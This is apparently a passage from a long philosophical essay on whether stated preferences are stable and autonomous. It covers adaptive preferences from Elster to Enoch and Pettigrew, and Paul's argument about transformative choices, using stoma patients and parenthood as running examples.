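The separation is imperfect because sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights. A person who answers carelessly will seem to have different priorities in each session even if their priorities never change. This may be one reason why the two measures were so strongly correlated (0.65). The 153 people in the last group also spent less time on each decision than the 55 who had unsteady answers but a steadier model, which fits carelessness at least as well as changing priorities.

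Even a clear trend can have more than one explanation. People who came to rely on fewer details may have worked out what they cared about, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Or they may have tired of the questions and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show why a person changed.

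The instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained AI models on part of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group. For the unsteady people, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions.

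Some of this error would remain no matter how good the model was, because nobody can reliably predict a slip. The growth in error is more troubling, since it suggests that some people were moving away from the way of deciding that the model had learned, and copying their old answers more accurately would not correct for that change.

People with no medical role made these judgements about strangers, over days rather than years. A patient deciding about their own body has more reason to think hard and may be more consistent. But patients will usually face the kind of choice on which people were least consistent, with several considerations on each side.

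### A test for a settled preference

An assessor can adapt this method for one person. Ask about the choice, wait a few days, and ask again without reminding the person of their first answer. A single repetition is a weak test. Suppose someone departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance that two answers will match is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

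Someone answering a two-option question at random would repeat their first answer half the time, so one matching answer is weak evidence of a settled preference. Few patients will put up with the same question ten times, so it helps to ask about closely related choices as well, such as how much extra risk of recurrence they would accept to avoid a stoma.

The assessor should also change the wording while keeping the facts the same. They might describe a treatment first by the number of patients whose cancer returns and then by the number whose cancer does not, or ask which option the patient would rule out instead of which they would choose. If the preferred option changes with the wording, the patient probably has no settled preference. Consistent answers are better evidence of a settled preference, but it can still rest on a bad forecast.

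When an answer changes, the assessor can ask why before suggesting an explanation. A good reason includes something the assessor can check, such as a side effect the patient hadn't known about or a conversation with someone who has a stoma. It should also affect the patient's answers to related questions. A patient who now says they can't face years of scans should be less willing to accept other treatments that require them. People can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so a confident explanation deserves little weight if the patient's answers to related questions don't change.

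If a patient's preference changes without a reason, the options may be almost equally good for them, in which case it matters less which one they get. To check, the assessor can ask the patient to suppose that one option is slightly better, for instance that it needs fewer hospital visits. If the options were nearly equal, the patient should now choose the improved one. If they still can't decide, they probably haven't worked out how to weigh the things they care about, and more time or help would be more useful than more questions.

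When collecting the views of a group, dropping the people who fail such a test can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the least consistent raters from data used to train AI systems flipped the majority verdict on what was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

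## Deciding when an adapted preference should be discounted

A person may state a preference consistently and give coherent reasons for it, yet hold it only because nothing else was available. Philosophers disagree about when to discount such a preference, that is, to give it less weight than usual. The answer may depend on whether the preference is being used as evidence of what would be good for the person, whether they have consented to something, or whether anyone has treated them unjustly.

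### Sour grapes and character planning

Jon Elster started much of the modern debate with *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster used the fox to criticize utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he could not have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

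Elster contrasted the fox with people who plan their own characters. These people know that an option is closed and deliberately learn to want something they can have. For example, a patient who finds out that a stoma is permanent might try to take more pleasure in activities it does not affect. The fox's preference changes without his awareness. Elster thought that this kind of change undermines autonomy but that character planning need not.

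Elster did not say what makes a preference autonomous, however. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains that Elster considered defining autonomous desires as ones that people have deliberately chosen or modified, but rejected the idea. He instead treated autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever is left after excluding desires formed in one of a few irrational ways. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need some idea of autonomy to decide which ways of forming a desire to exclude. Lack of awareness cannot be enough to exclude a desire, since people rarely set out to feel hungry or sleepy.

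Luc Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. A fox who still loves sweet fruit, and has no evidence that these grapes are sour, has no reason of his own to turn them down. An assessor could look for this mismatch by asking about related choices, but someone who has adapted thoroughly may have brought all their other preferences into line too.

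### What the person would want if nothing were ruled out

Many apparent examples of adapted preferences are not adapted preferences. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose great music and chooses philosophy. Her preferences have not adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. They would have adapted only if she came to prefer philosophy to composing even supposing that she could have been a great composer. Giving up composing because she learned how much it would harm her friendships would not be adaptation either.

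Enoch makes the same point about colostomies, citing the philosopher Peter Railton. Patients can be happier than they expected and still prefer a life without the bag. The patients who felt about as well as anyone else but would give up 18 months of life to be rid of their stoma fit this description, so they had no adapted preference to discount. Other patients may have an adapted preference, since people with a stoma in the English study seemed not to mind whether a treatment left them with it. An assessor can find out by asking whether the patient would accept a safe, painless reversal.

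Even a genuine adapted preference may be reasonable. Enoch thinks such preferences often respond to the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, the pain of wanting something unattainable is a reason to stop wanting it, but it does not make the thing less desirable. A preference formed this way is irrational in one respect, but it may still be very useful, and Enoch sees no reason to think it any less the person's own.

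Dale Dorsey has defended the view that adaptation is never itself what is wrong with a preference. Suppose two people prefer living in the country to living in a city. One always has, and the other came to prefer it after losing a job in the city. If they know both lives equally well and now like the same things about the country, it is hard to see why the second person's preference should count for less. If it should, the reason must be something else, such as ignorance or pressure, which would also count against the first person's preference if it were present there. On this view, an assessor has to identify that further fault, and the main theories of adaptive preference differ over what it is.

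### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen wrote about the beggar without hope, the housewife under her husband's control and the long-term unemployed, who all have much more at stake than the fox. They learn to enjoy small mercies and suppress their suffering to carry on. Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that such people need not be fooling themselves. Many know exactly how much they suffer and work hard to suppress it, which makes them more like Elster's character planners than like the fox. The worry is what others may conclude from their contentment, since a government that aimed only to satisfy people's wants could spend very little on them.

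The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that Elster's approach would cast doubt on far too many ordinary preferences, so she gave less importance to how a preference arose and more to what the person prefers. Most adults have given up their childhood career ambitions, often without knowing why, and few people think this makes their commitment to their present work suspect. A preference for going without health, education or physical safety is more worrying, however it arose.

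Attempts to measure freedom run into a similar problem. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, imagines Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. One way to compare his freedom before and after the ban is to combine the two sets of options, find his favourite, and see which set contains it:

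- Before Bob adapts, his favourite is medicine. The old set (doctor or farmer) contains it and the new set (farmer only) does not, so the ban has made him less free.
- After he adapts, his favourite is farming. Both sets contain it, so the ban appears to have cost him no freedom.

Hardly anyone would accept the second result. Costella's solution is to count what options contribute to self-expression. Choosing a job expresses a person's values only if they had other jobs to turn down, and Bob has lost that means of self-expression whether or not he still wants to be a doctor.

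### Hidden causes

Colburn keeps Elster's focus on how a preference arose but tries to say more exactly what can go wrong. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person does not decide for themselves when a covert influence explains their preference. An influence is covert if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience leaves wanting some. People who discover the trick must either find another reason to want ice cream or see the desire as foreign to them. Likewise, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while admitting that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

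This explains why character planning is different, since the planner knows the cause and acts on it openly. It also gives no reason to discount hunger and tiredness, because learning where those desires come from does not undermine them.

A test for covert influence misses the most complete kinds of influence. Begon imagines a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher kept undermining her. If she rejects the teacher's opinion of women, she could not accept it as her reason for giving up, so the influence was covert. But suppose the teacher convinced her that science is not for women. She can then learn exactly what the teacher did and approve of it, so the influence is not covert, even though the teacher has done her more harm. Colburn says that a person must be free of covert influence to decide for themselves, but not that this is enough. One could therefore still object to the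 teacher on other grounds, but Colburn does not say what they are.

### Endorsement on reflection

Donald Bruckner (2009) argued that many adapted preferences are rational and worth acting on, provided that the person would endorse them on reflection. This test relies on the person's own judgment, not someone else's idea of a good life. It also gives a sensible answer about the teenager who came to prefer philosophy to music. If she thinks it over and is glad of the change, an outsider seems to have little reason to discount her new preference.

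Enoch's counterexample is a woman from a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, she wants to be a person who wants it, and no part of her objects. Enoch thinks her wholehearted endorsement shows how deep the oppression goes. Colburn discusses a related case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife does not want to wash the dishes but wishes she were more obedient. Her reluctance may well be more her own than her wish to be obedient.

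Bruckner recognized another problem in deciding how much reflection to require. People who reflect only a little can endorse preferences that contradict one another, but nobody would meet a standard that required knowing everything relevant.

### Basic flourishing

Nussbaum would judge the hungry woman's preference against a list of central human goods. The advantage is that we can recognize what is happening to the woman even if she approves of it. Nussbaum would trust a woman's desire for economic independence even if she had not thought about it, but would not trust another woman's acceptance of physical abuse even if she had thought about it carefully.

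Enoch argues that what a preference is for cannot determine whether it should be discounted. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, in a place where nobody expects this of women, and her choice could be entirely her own. Conversely, someone might use unjust means to give a person better preferences, and these would not be the person's own even though what they are for is unobjectionable. Critics also object that Nussbaum's approach shows less respect to people who sincerely reject something on her list.

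Some preferences are troubling even though the things preferred are not very bad. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) borrows Virginia Woolf's example of the "Angel in the House", who takes the worst piece of chicken, sits in the draught and never has a wish of her own. The same preferences might seem odd but almost admirable in a man from a fairly equal society who had thought about how to live.

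Serene Khader considers both the content of a preference and its history. In Begon's summary, Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is incompatible with the person's basic well-being, formed under unjust conditions, and would disappear given better conditions or information. An oppressed woman's taste for pineapple over mango is not adaptive, because it does her no harm. Nor is a preference for a dangerous sport that someone develops in good circumstances. The third condition helps to separate adaptation from lasting conviction, but it may exclude the worst cases, in which people have absorbed a low opinion of themselves so thoroughly that better conditions come too late to change it.

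### Injustice in the preference's history

Enoch himself proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust treatment of the person helped to shape it. The hungry woman's society routinely violates her rights, and her preference is one of the results. Enoch thinks that when she acts on it, she is closer to being used by others than to directing her own life. Nobody has wronged the fox, so his preference is autonomous, even if it is irrational. It would be less autonomous if he had a right to the grapes and someone had taken them away.

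A link to an injustice does not always count against a preference. Enoch describes a kidnap victim who spends years in a room with a piano and still loves playing after being released. The kidnapping led to the love of playing, but the fact that it was unjust played no part. Enoch admits he has no exact rule for which links count. A preference can also be more or less autonomous, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A person can make a preference shaped by injustice their own, perhaps by recognizing where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

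Pettigrew gives a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society values self-sufficiency, but he cannot overcome the attacks and police intimidation alone. He reluctantly joins an activist group, and over time, working with others becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now choose to fight alongside them even if he could win alone. Oppression removed the option he used to prefer and his preference adapted, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the new preference any less his own. Enoch could reply that the man has since made it his own. That may be right, but without an account of how people do this, Enoch could give the same reply in almost any case where his view seems to give the wrong verdict.

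Pettigrew also suspects that the test is circular. A society might bring women up to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-interested, then give each group roles that suit those preferences. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but Enoch's test needs to know whether the society is oppressive to decide whether they are. Enoch can avoid the circularity by defining the injustice without appealing to adaptive preferences, for instance as a denial of equal rights. The test then relies on a theory of rights that some people will dispute, including some of those whose preferences it would discount.

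Two years later, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew looked more closely at how injustice shapes preferences. In one example, a family punishes someone for ever wanting anything for themselves, until they sincerely want only what other people want, and so they give a visitor an ornament. In another, a patient agrees to a dangerous operation because everything they have read and heard has taught them that a life without work is worthless. Pettigrew thinks that neither consent is fully effective. In a third, Holt has never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that penalizes childless people. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees being a parent, and Holt later agrees to have another.

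Pettigrew regards Holt's second consent as fully effective. The pressure brought Holt into contact with a child but left Holt free to decide how to regard the experience. The threat of punishment leaves much less freedom. The patient has some freedom but has never encountered another way of thinking. These mechanisms may be hard to tell apart in practice. A parent who regretted having a child would probably face stigma too, so Holt had some of the same motives for self-persuasion as the person with the ornament.

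The patient in the second example also shows why we cannot discount only the preferences of people who have adapted. Someone who has only ever heard a stoma described as shameful may refuse one for reasons as suspect as those of a patient who has come to accept it.

Discounting a preference does not by itself justify overriding it. Enoch claims only that it removes one of the usual objections to interference, and there may be many others, such as the harm interference would do. Outsiders may also have misread the choice. A woman who becomes a man's third wife may be choosing the best option her community allows, in which case taking it away would make her worse off. Still, her agreeing to that marriage over the alternatives does not mean she has agreed to having such poor alternatives.

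### Misleading about well-being or about justice

Begon doubts that any single test can work, because people use preferences for different purposes. A preference can be a bad guide to what is good for the person, to what justice requires, to both or to neither. For well-being, Begon adopts Colburn's test of whether the preference depends on a covert influence. For justice, Begon asks whether the person has adapted to lacking something they were entitled to.

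Suppose a deaf person no longer wants to hear music or take part in politics, in both cases because of influences they would reject if they knew about them. Both preferences may mislead us about the person's well-being. Begon thinks only the preference about politics misleads us about what justice requires, since people are entitled to a political voice but not to every kind of aesthetic experience.

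Other adapted preferences are misleading only as evidence about justice. A disabled person whom employers keep turning away may decide to care less about work and more about friends and hobbies. They know why they changed, and the change makes sense, so their new priorities may be a good guide to what would improve their life as things stand. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that disabled people do not need access to jobs, or that this person gave up work voluntarily.

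The remedy depends on how far the person has adapted. Some disabled students stay away from a university that makes no provision for them but would go to an accessible one. They have adapted what they choose but not what they want, so the remedy is to ask them what they need and make the university accessible. A student who has come to believe that university is not for people like them may also need help to see it as a real possibility.

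Begon's distinction depends on a view about justice. On some theories, people are entitled to whatever best promotes their well-being, so a reliable guide to their well-being would also be a reliable guide to what they are owed. Begon acknowledges this, but has in mind theories on which people are owed certain opportunities or resources. On these theories, people's values help to settle what they are owed, but their being satisfied does not show that they have received it.

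### Whether disabled people's satisfaction is evidence

Many disabled people say that their lives are going well, and some refuse cures. Non-disabled people sometimes dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this dismissal is circular. It assumes that disability is a serious misfortune and explains the satisfaction as a way of coping with it, but disabled people's testimony is evidence about whether that assumption is true. Without the assumption, their satisfaction is no more suspicious than anyone else's.

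Barnes argues that if Nussbaum's list of central goods includes bodily health, and a disability counts as a lack of it, then nobody's preference for life with a disability can count as reliable. Barnes also warns that careless talk of adaptive preferences can entrench prejudice by giving people a respectable reason to ignore a group they already tend not to believe.

One reply is to describe the central goods more generally. Begon suggests that people are entitled to mobility rather than walking, and to aesthetic experience rather than hearing. A wheelchair user who sees no great value in walking may have all the mobility they need and value it as much as anyone. Nussbaum's approach would then give no reason to distrust their preference.

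Barnes's objection also has less force against tests that do not assume that disability is bad. An assessor can look for a covert influence without deciding whether disability is bad, provided they look just as hard when a non-disabled person is satisfied. Enoch's test is harder to apply fairly because many disabled people have suffered injustice, and an assessor could easily assume that injustice produced their satisfaction. The assessor would need evidence that it did, and that the satisfaction does not come simply from knowing what life with the impairment is like.

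Begon also replies that if we gave up the idea of adaptive preferences altogether, people who have stopped noticing that others mistreat them might never get redress, because they do not complain. Barnes keeps the idea but would apply it only where there is "a clear disconnect" between a preference and the rest of the person's life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. This test fits a woman who says she wants to stay with a violent partner but lives in fear. Begon objects that it misses women who have absorbed everyday sexism without distress. It may also wrongly include people who are anxious about something they do want on the whole, such as a demanding job.

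Barnes is right that just calling disabled people's testimony adaptive does not refute it, but the testimony is not conclusive either. The panel studies found that people's satisfaction tends to fall when they become disabled and often stays lower, and this finding does not depend on assuming that disability is bad. But an average cannot show that a particular person is wrong about their own life, or how much of the fall is due to the impairment and how much to lost income or the way other people behave.

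### Good to have but bad to be led into

The weight an adapted preference deserves can also depend on whether it is judged before or after the person adapts. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that a preference can be good for the person who now has it even though it was bad for them to be led into it. Some experiences change what people care about. After such an experience, the life a person has adapted to may suit them better than the life they missed, even though they might have done better to have a different experience and develop different preferences in the first place. Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

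Suppose a girl who is good at science grows up in a family that steers her towards keeping house. At 50 she loves her home and has no interest in science, so sending her to university would probably do her little good. At 15, though, she might have had a better life ahead of her as a scientist. Her contentment is a good reason to leave her alone now, but it does not justify steering her granddaughter the same way.

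Adapted preferences are especially awkward for subjectivists about well-being, who think things are good for people because people want, like or value them. Their view seems to imply that a woman who wants very little and gets it is doing well. Many subjectivists avoid this by idealizing, which means counting only the attitudes she would have under better conditions, such as full autonomy. Lemaire (2020) rejects this approach in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, arguing that it is a mistake to erase or replace people's adapted attitudes, and that subjectivists can explain without idealizing why there can be more to a person's well-being than satisfying them.

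One possible explanation is that people often come to like things they did not want beforehand. A woman who has never asked for money of her own may enjoy having it. The money could then make her life better by her own standards, without any need to deny that her present pleasures count. But on this approach, if she would never come to value the money, having it would do nothing for her well-being. A subjectivist who does not idealize preferences has to accept that and object to her situation on grounds of justice instead.

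Enoch doubts more generally that subjectivists can discount a preference because of its history. If a preference is like an itch, there is a reason to satisfy it whatever its cause. If it is more like a judgement about what is worth having, its history could matter. But then what is worth having seems to matter more than the preference, and it is unclear why anyone would base a theory of well-being on preferences.

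### Two contented people

The tests disagree most clearly when applied to different kinds of contentment. Suppose a patient has had a permanent stoma for ten years and would now refuse a safe reversal. The stoma was medically necessary, and the doctors were honest about it. Suppose also that a woman lives in a country where women cannot vote or own property, and would refuse both rights if offered them. She knows how her upbringing shaped her and approves of it. Both people would endorse their preferences on reflection.

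| Test | Stoma patient | Woman with few rights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | Discount if the patient could not admit why they changed | Do not discount |
| Endorsement on reflection | Do not discount | Do not discount |
| Basic flourishing | Depends on whether bodily health includes normal bowels | Discount |
| Basic flourishing and unjust conditions | Do not discount | Discount if better conditions would change her mind |
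| Injustice | Do not discount | Discount, unless she has made the preference her own |

Reflective endorsement cannot distinguish the patient's preference from the woman's. The test for a hidden cause may count against only the patient's preference, while the test for injustice counts against only the woman's.

A doctor deciding whether to reverse the stoma should respect the patient's refusal on any of these tests. Even if the preference began as sour grapes, the patient has to live with the result, and the doctor has no better preference to put in its place. Someone else deciding whether to have a stoma should be more careful about relying on that refusal. If the patient stopped wanting a reversal only because it was impossible, the refusal is weak evidence that life with a stoma is as good as life without one. The refusal is much better evidence if ten years' experience changed the patient's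 mind.

The woman's preference may be a fair guide to what would please her now. It does not show that her country treats her justly, and it does not represent the views of women who want the vote. The government can give her the right to vote without overriding her, because she need not use it.

A change in the patient's history could change the verdict. Suppose the hospital never mentioned watch-and-wait because it did not think poor patients were worth the extra appointments. Under Enoch's test, the patient's acceptance of the stoma might count for less, even if their mood and reasons were the same. An assessor using that test would have to ask how the hospital treated the patient as well as what the patient wants.

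## Judging choices whose outcome cannot be imagined beforehand

A person can form a preference freely and still be unable to judge the outcome they prefer. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people are often in this position when they make the biggest choices of their lives. She calls an experience transformative if it changes what people care about and they cannot know what it is like until they have it. Her main example is having a first child. If she is right, someone who decides whether to become a parent by thinking carefully about what it would be like has not chosen rationally, whichever way they decide.

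### Vampires and first children

*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) retells the imaginary case that opens the book. Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted tell you that they love it, and that you can't understand the appeal until you have done it. You have learned everything a human can learn about vampires, but you still don't know what it is like to be one. You also have a reason to distrust what your friends say, since the bite may have changed what they want.

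Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the same reasoning to someone who has no children but is healthy and can afford one. They compare what life would be like for them with a child and without one, and pick whichever seems better. The argument against choosing this way has four steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person must give each possible outcome at least an approximate value and weigh it by how likely it is.
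2. Someone choosing in the ordinary way values being a parent by what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having their own child is like before they have one.
4. So the person has no rational basis for giving that outcome any value, and cannot rationally choose in this way.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Paul supports it with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has lived only in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns something new when she first sees red. Paul adds that Mary cannot tell beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks prospective parents are in the same position. Looking after other people's children does not prepare them, because it does not bring the hormonal changes of new parenthood or the bond with one's own child. People who decide against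 having children face the same difficulty, since they are turning down a life whose value they cannot judge.

According to Paul, more cautious rules for choosing, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, do not help. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow that rule by ordering the steak, because they know roughly how unpleasant a bad fish dish would be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, does not know how unpleasant it would be, so they cannot follow the rule. Paul's claim seems too strong, because a person who has never tried Vegemite can still be sure that a mouthful will not be as bad as a broken leg. Setting limits like this on an outcome's value is often enough to make a choice, though the limits for having a child are much wider.

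Paul's conclusion covers only choices based on what the experience would be like. Someone who wants an heir or more help on the farm has a different reason to have a child, although being a parent might turn out so good or so bad that it outweighs that reason. Paul also accepts the harsh consequence that when people who cannot have children grieve for the experience they expected, their grief is not rational, though she does not call it wrong or unreasonable. Some readers will conclude that her standard of rationality is too strict.

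### Not knowing, and becoming someone else

A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about, but either can happen without the other. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but hardly ever changes what they care about. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew imagines someone who knows exactly how adopting a child would change them. This person now values time with friends above time with family. Adopting would give them more time with family and lead them to value it more, so they would prefer whichever life they had chosen. More information about parenthood would not help, because they need to decide how much weight to give their earlier and later preferences.

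A change in preferences also makes other people's reports harder to use. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) compares the contented vampires to people who have had a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone was happy after the operation, that would be a poor reason to have one. When an experience causes people to approve of it, their approval is not independent evidence that it was worth having. But a lobotomy damages a person's judgement, and having a child does not obviously do so. Parents can remember their earlier lives and compare, even if they judge by their new tastes, so their approval is still evidence, though weaker than it looks.

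This kind of ignorance differs from the forecasting errors that psychologists study. Football fans who exaggerate how long a defeat will upset them know what defeat feels like, so more careful thought may help them. On Paul's account, a prospective parent has no such knowledge to start from, so thinking more carefully would not help, just as it would not teach Mary what red looks like. Paul also doubts that art or a trained imagination can fill the gap. For example, she thinks someone who has only seen a film about the Vietnam War could not credibly tell a veteran that they know what it was like.

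The same person can have both problems. Someone deciding whether to have a child may forget that they will still have friends and a job. This is focalism, and an assessor can help with it. But if Paul is right, imagining parenthood more vividly would make them more confident in their prediction without making it more accurate.

### Treating one's own values as uncertain

Decision theory already deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, argues that people can treat uncertainty about their own values in the same way. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can use the reports of existing parents to estimate how much they might value parenthood and how likely each possibility is. They can then calculate which option is best without knowing what being a parent is like.

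In Pettigrew's invented example, someone is deciding whether to apply to adopt and is certain that the application would succeed. Parents fall into three groups:

| Value of being a parent | Share of parents | Value × share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| −12 | 30% | −3.6 |
| Expected value | | −0.8 |

If remaining childless is worth 0, this person should not apply, even though 70 per cent of parents in the example are glad to be parents, because the unhappy parents together lose more than the others gain. But a small change in the proportions can reverse this result. If the unhappy group were 20 per cent of parents, and the other two groups grew in proportion, the expected value would be 0.8 and the person should apply. The two options are equally good when the unhappy group is 25 per cent.

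A small error in the shares can therefore reverse the decision, and the shares may be different for adoptive parents, or for parents with a lot of help from relatives, than for parents in general. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that someone who cannot rule out such differences does not know the probabilities, and that people should not base a momentous choice on probabilities they don't know. Pettigrew replies that, by this reasoning, a doctor should not rely on a trial in which a treatment cured 98 per cent of patients, since the doctor's own patient might belong to a group with worse results. His reply is a good reason to think the problem is not peculiar to transformative experiences, but the problem is just as serious for someone deciding whether to adopt.

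The values are uncertain too. A common way to measure them is to ask what gamble a person would accept. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If someone values a third outcome for certain as much as a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5 to them. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell objects that this method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience worthwhile. Mountaineers would not value a climb in the same way if it were perfectly safe, and Randell thinks many transformative choices are similar. Parents may also use a rating scale differently from someone deciding whether to have a child.

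### Whether choosing by statistics is alienating

Paul accepts that people can do this calculation, but thinks that anyone who chose by it would be alienated from their own decision. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, she warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". In one of her examples, Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the figures. In another, Anne has always expected to be miserable as a mother but has a child because of the figures. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, because neither woman's own feelings affect what she does.

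Pettigrew answers that learning from other people is different from obeying them. Suppose a survey finds that 70 per cent of parents place a high value on being a parent, and Sally concludes that there is a 70 per cent chance that she would too. If she then learned that the people surveyed disagreed with her about everything else, she would stop relying on the survey, because she was using it to find out about herself. Her lifelong wish for a child can also enter the calculation if people who want children tend to value having them more. Paul thought in 2015 that there was too little evidence to tailor the figures to a person's psychology in this way, but better studies could provide it.

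Paul later argues that people can learn from others that they will like an outcome without learning what it is like. This point is harder to answer. Someone could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight, but he would still not know what green is like. A woman with a thriving career may believe experts who tell her that she would be happier as a mother, but still not understand what she would be giving up part of her career for. That is a real loss, but it is not clear that it makes her choice irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment from *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015), in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems perfectly rational to look. Paul replies that people who look because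 others had a good experience are not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. That is true, but she still needs to show why a life choice must have that basis.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is to change what the choice is about. People can choose to become parents because they want to discover what that life is like and who they will become, or decline because they would rather keep the life and self they have. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, Bykvist (2015) explains that discovery is meant to have value whether the experience itself is good or bad, so a person can know that value in advance.

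This gives Paul an argument against paternalism. Suppose experts could show that a woman who does not want children would be happier with them. She might accept their prediction and still choose not to have children, because she does not want to become someone who would be happy that way. On this view, her choice can deserve respect even though no forecast supports it.

But discovery seems too weak a reason for many of these choices. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, argues that it cannot justify a life choice when much more important values are at stake. *Choosing to be changed* objects that appealing to discovery leaves out moral reasons and the person's practical identity, their sense of who they are and what they are committed to. For example, a child might reasonably hope that their parents had wanted more than to find out what having a child was like.

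Agnes Callard points out that a wish for discovery gives no guidance when every option is new. The patient with rectal cancer may face this problem, because they cannot choose to carry on as before. Living with a permanent stoma would be a discovery, but so would living for years with frequent scans and the fear that the tumour will return.

Paul's proposal also conflicts with her earlier argument that a wish to pass on one's genes might not justify having a child, because the experience could be bad enough to outweigh that wish. A wish for discovery could be outweighed in the same way. If people have no idea how bad an experience might be, they cannot know that discovering what it is like is worthwhile, and any idea they do have can also be used in the ordinary calculation.

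### How much people can know in advance

Kauppinen would give less weight to what an experience is like. He thinks experience matters for how pleasant or unpleasant it is, but that people tend to overestimate how much their choices affect its pleasantness, and that other goods, such as achievement, matter more. Research on impact bias gives him some support, though less for lasting conditions such as disability. Paul agrees that other values count but thinks they rarely settle a choice of this kind. A woman who knows that both a career and a family are worthwhile may still want to know what each life would be like before giving up part of one for the other.

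Others think that people can know enough about the experience itself. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Prospective parents know that they will probably be short of sleep and money, and many have been short of both before. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about being a parent by helping to raise a much younger sibling or watching a close friend have a child. Paul replied that Harman's experience may have been so similar to being a parent that becoming one would not have been transformative for her. Paul can keep her argument by replying this way, but then nobody can assume that having a first child is transformative for any particular person.

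Paul's reply also treats knowing what an experience is like as something a person either has or lacks. Cath (2022), in *Transformative experiences and the equivocation objection*, argues that such knowledge comes in degrees. A childless person may lack a parent's full knowledge but know enough to put a rough value on the experience. How much a person needs to know depends on the alternatives. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of a trans person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. This person may not know what transitioning will be like, but choosing it can still be rational if life without it is bad enough.

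A patient who has never had a stoma also has partial knowledge. They know what it is like to be embarrassed in public or to plan a journey around toilets, but probably not what life is like once the bag is an ordinary part of their day. Paul's argument is much stronger for someone who would gain a new sense, because nothing in the life of a person blind from birth resembles seeing.

### Parenthood as a test

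If prospective parents should rely on statistics, they need good ones. Paul reviewed research published up to 2013 and found little sign that having children makes people happier on average. In many studies, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than people without children. Parents whose children had left home were about as satisfied as people who had never had any. One analysis of survey data divided parents by income, sex, education and other characteristics, and no group reported greater emotional well-being than non-parents. However, a 2013 study found that fathers were more satisfied with life than men without children, though mothers were no more satisfied than women without children.

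Paul suggests that anyone who accepted this evidence and ignored their own feelings would have to stay childless. That does not follow, because the studies mostly compare parents with other people who have no children. A chooser needs to know how parents' lives compare with the lives those same parents would have had without children, which no survey can measure. Parents and non-parents differ in health, money and whether they have a partner. Many people have children because they expect to enjoy them, so the average parent may be a poor guide for someone as reluctant as Anne. The childless group also includes both people who never wanted children and people who wanted them but could not have them.

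Following the same people over time removes some of these differences. But the apparent adaptation to a birth that Clark and colleagues found in the German panel is also an average for people who became parents, so it is not direct evidence about people who decided not to. Satisfaction may also be the wrong measure. The novelist Zadie Smith wrote that her child gave her not much pleasure but a strange mixture of terror, pain and delight, which she called joy. A parent could value that joy highly without rating their life as more satisfying.

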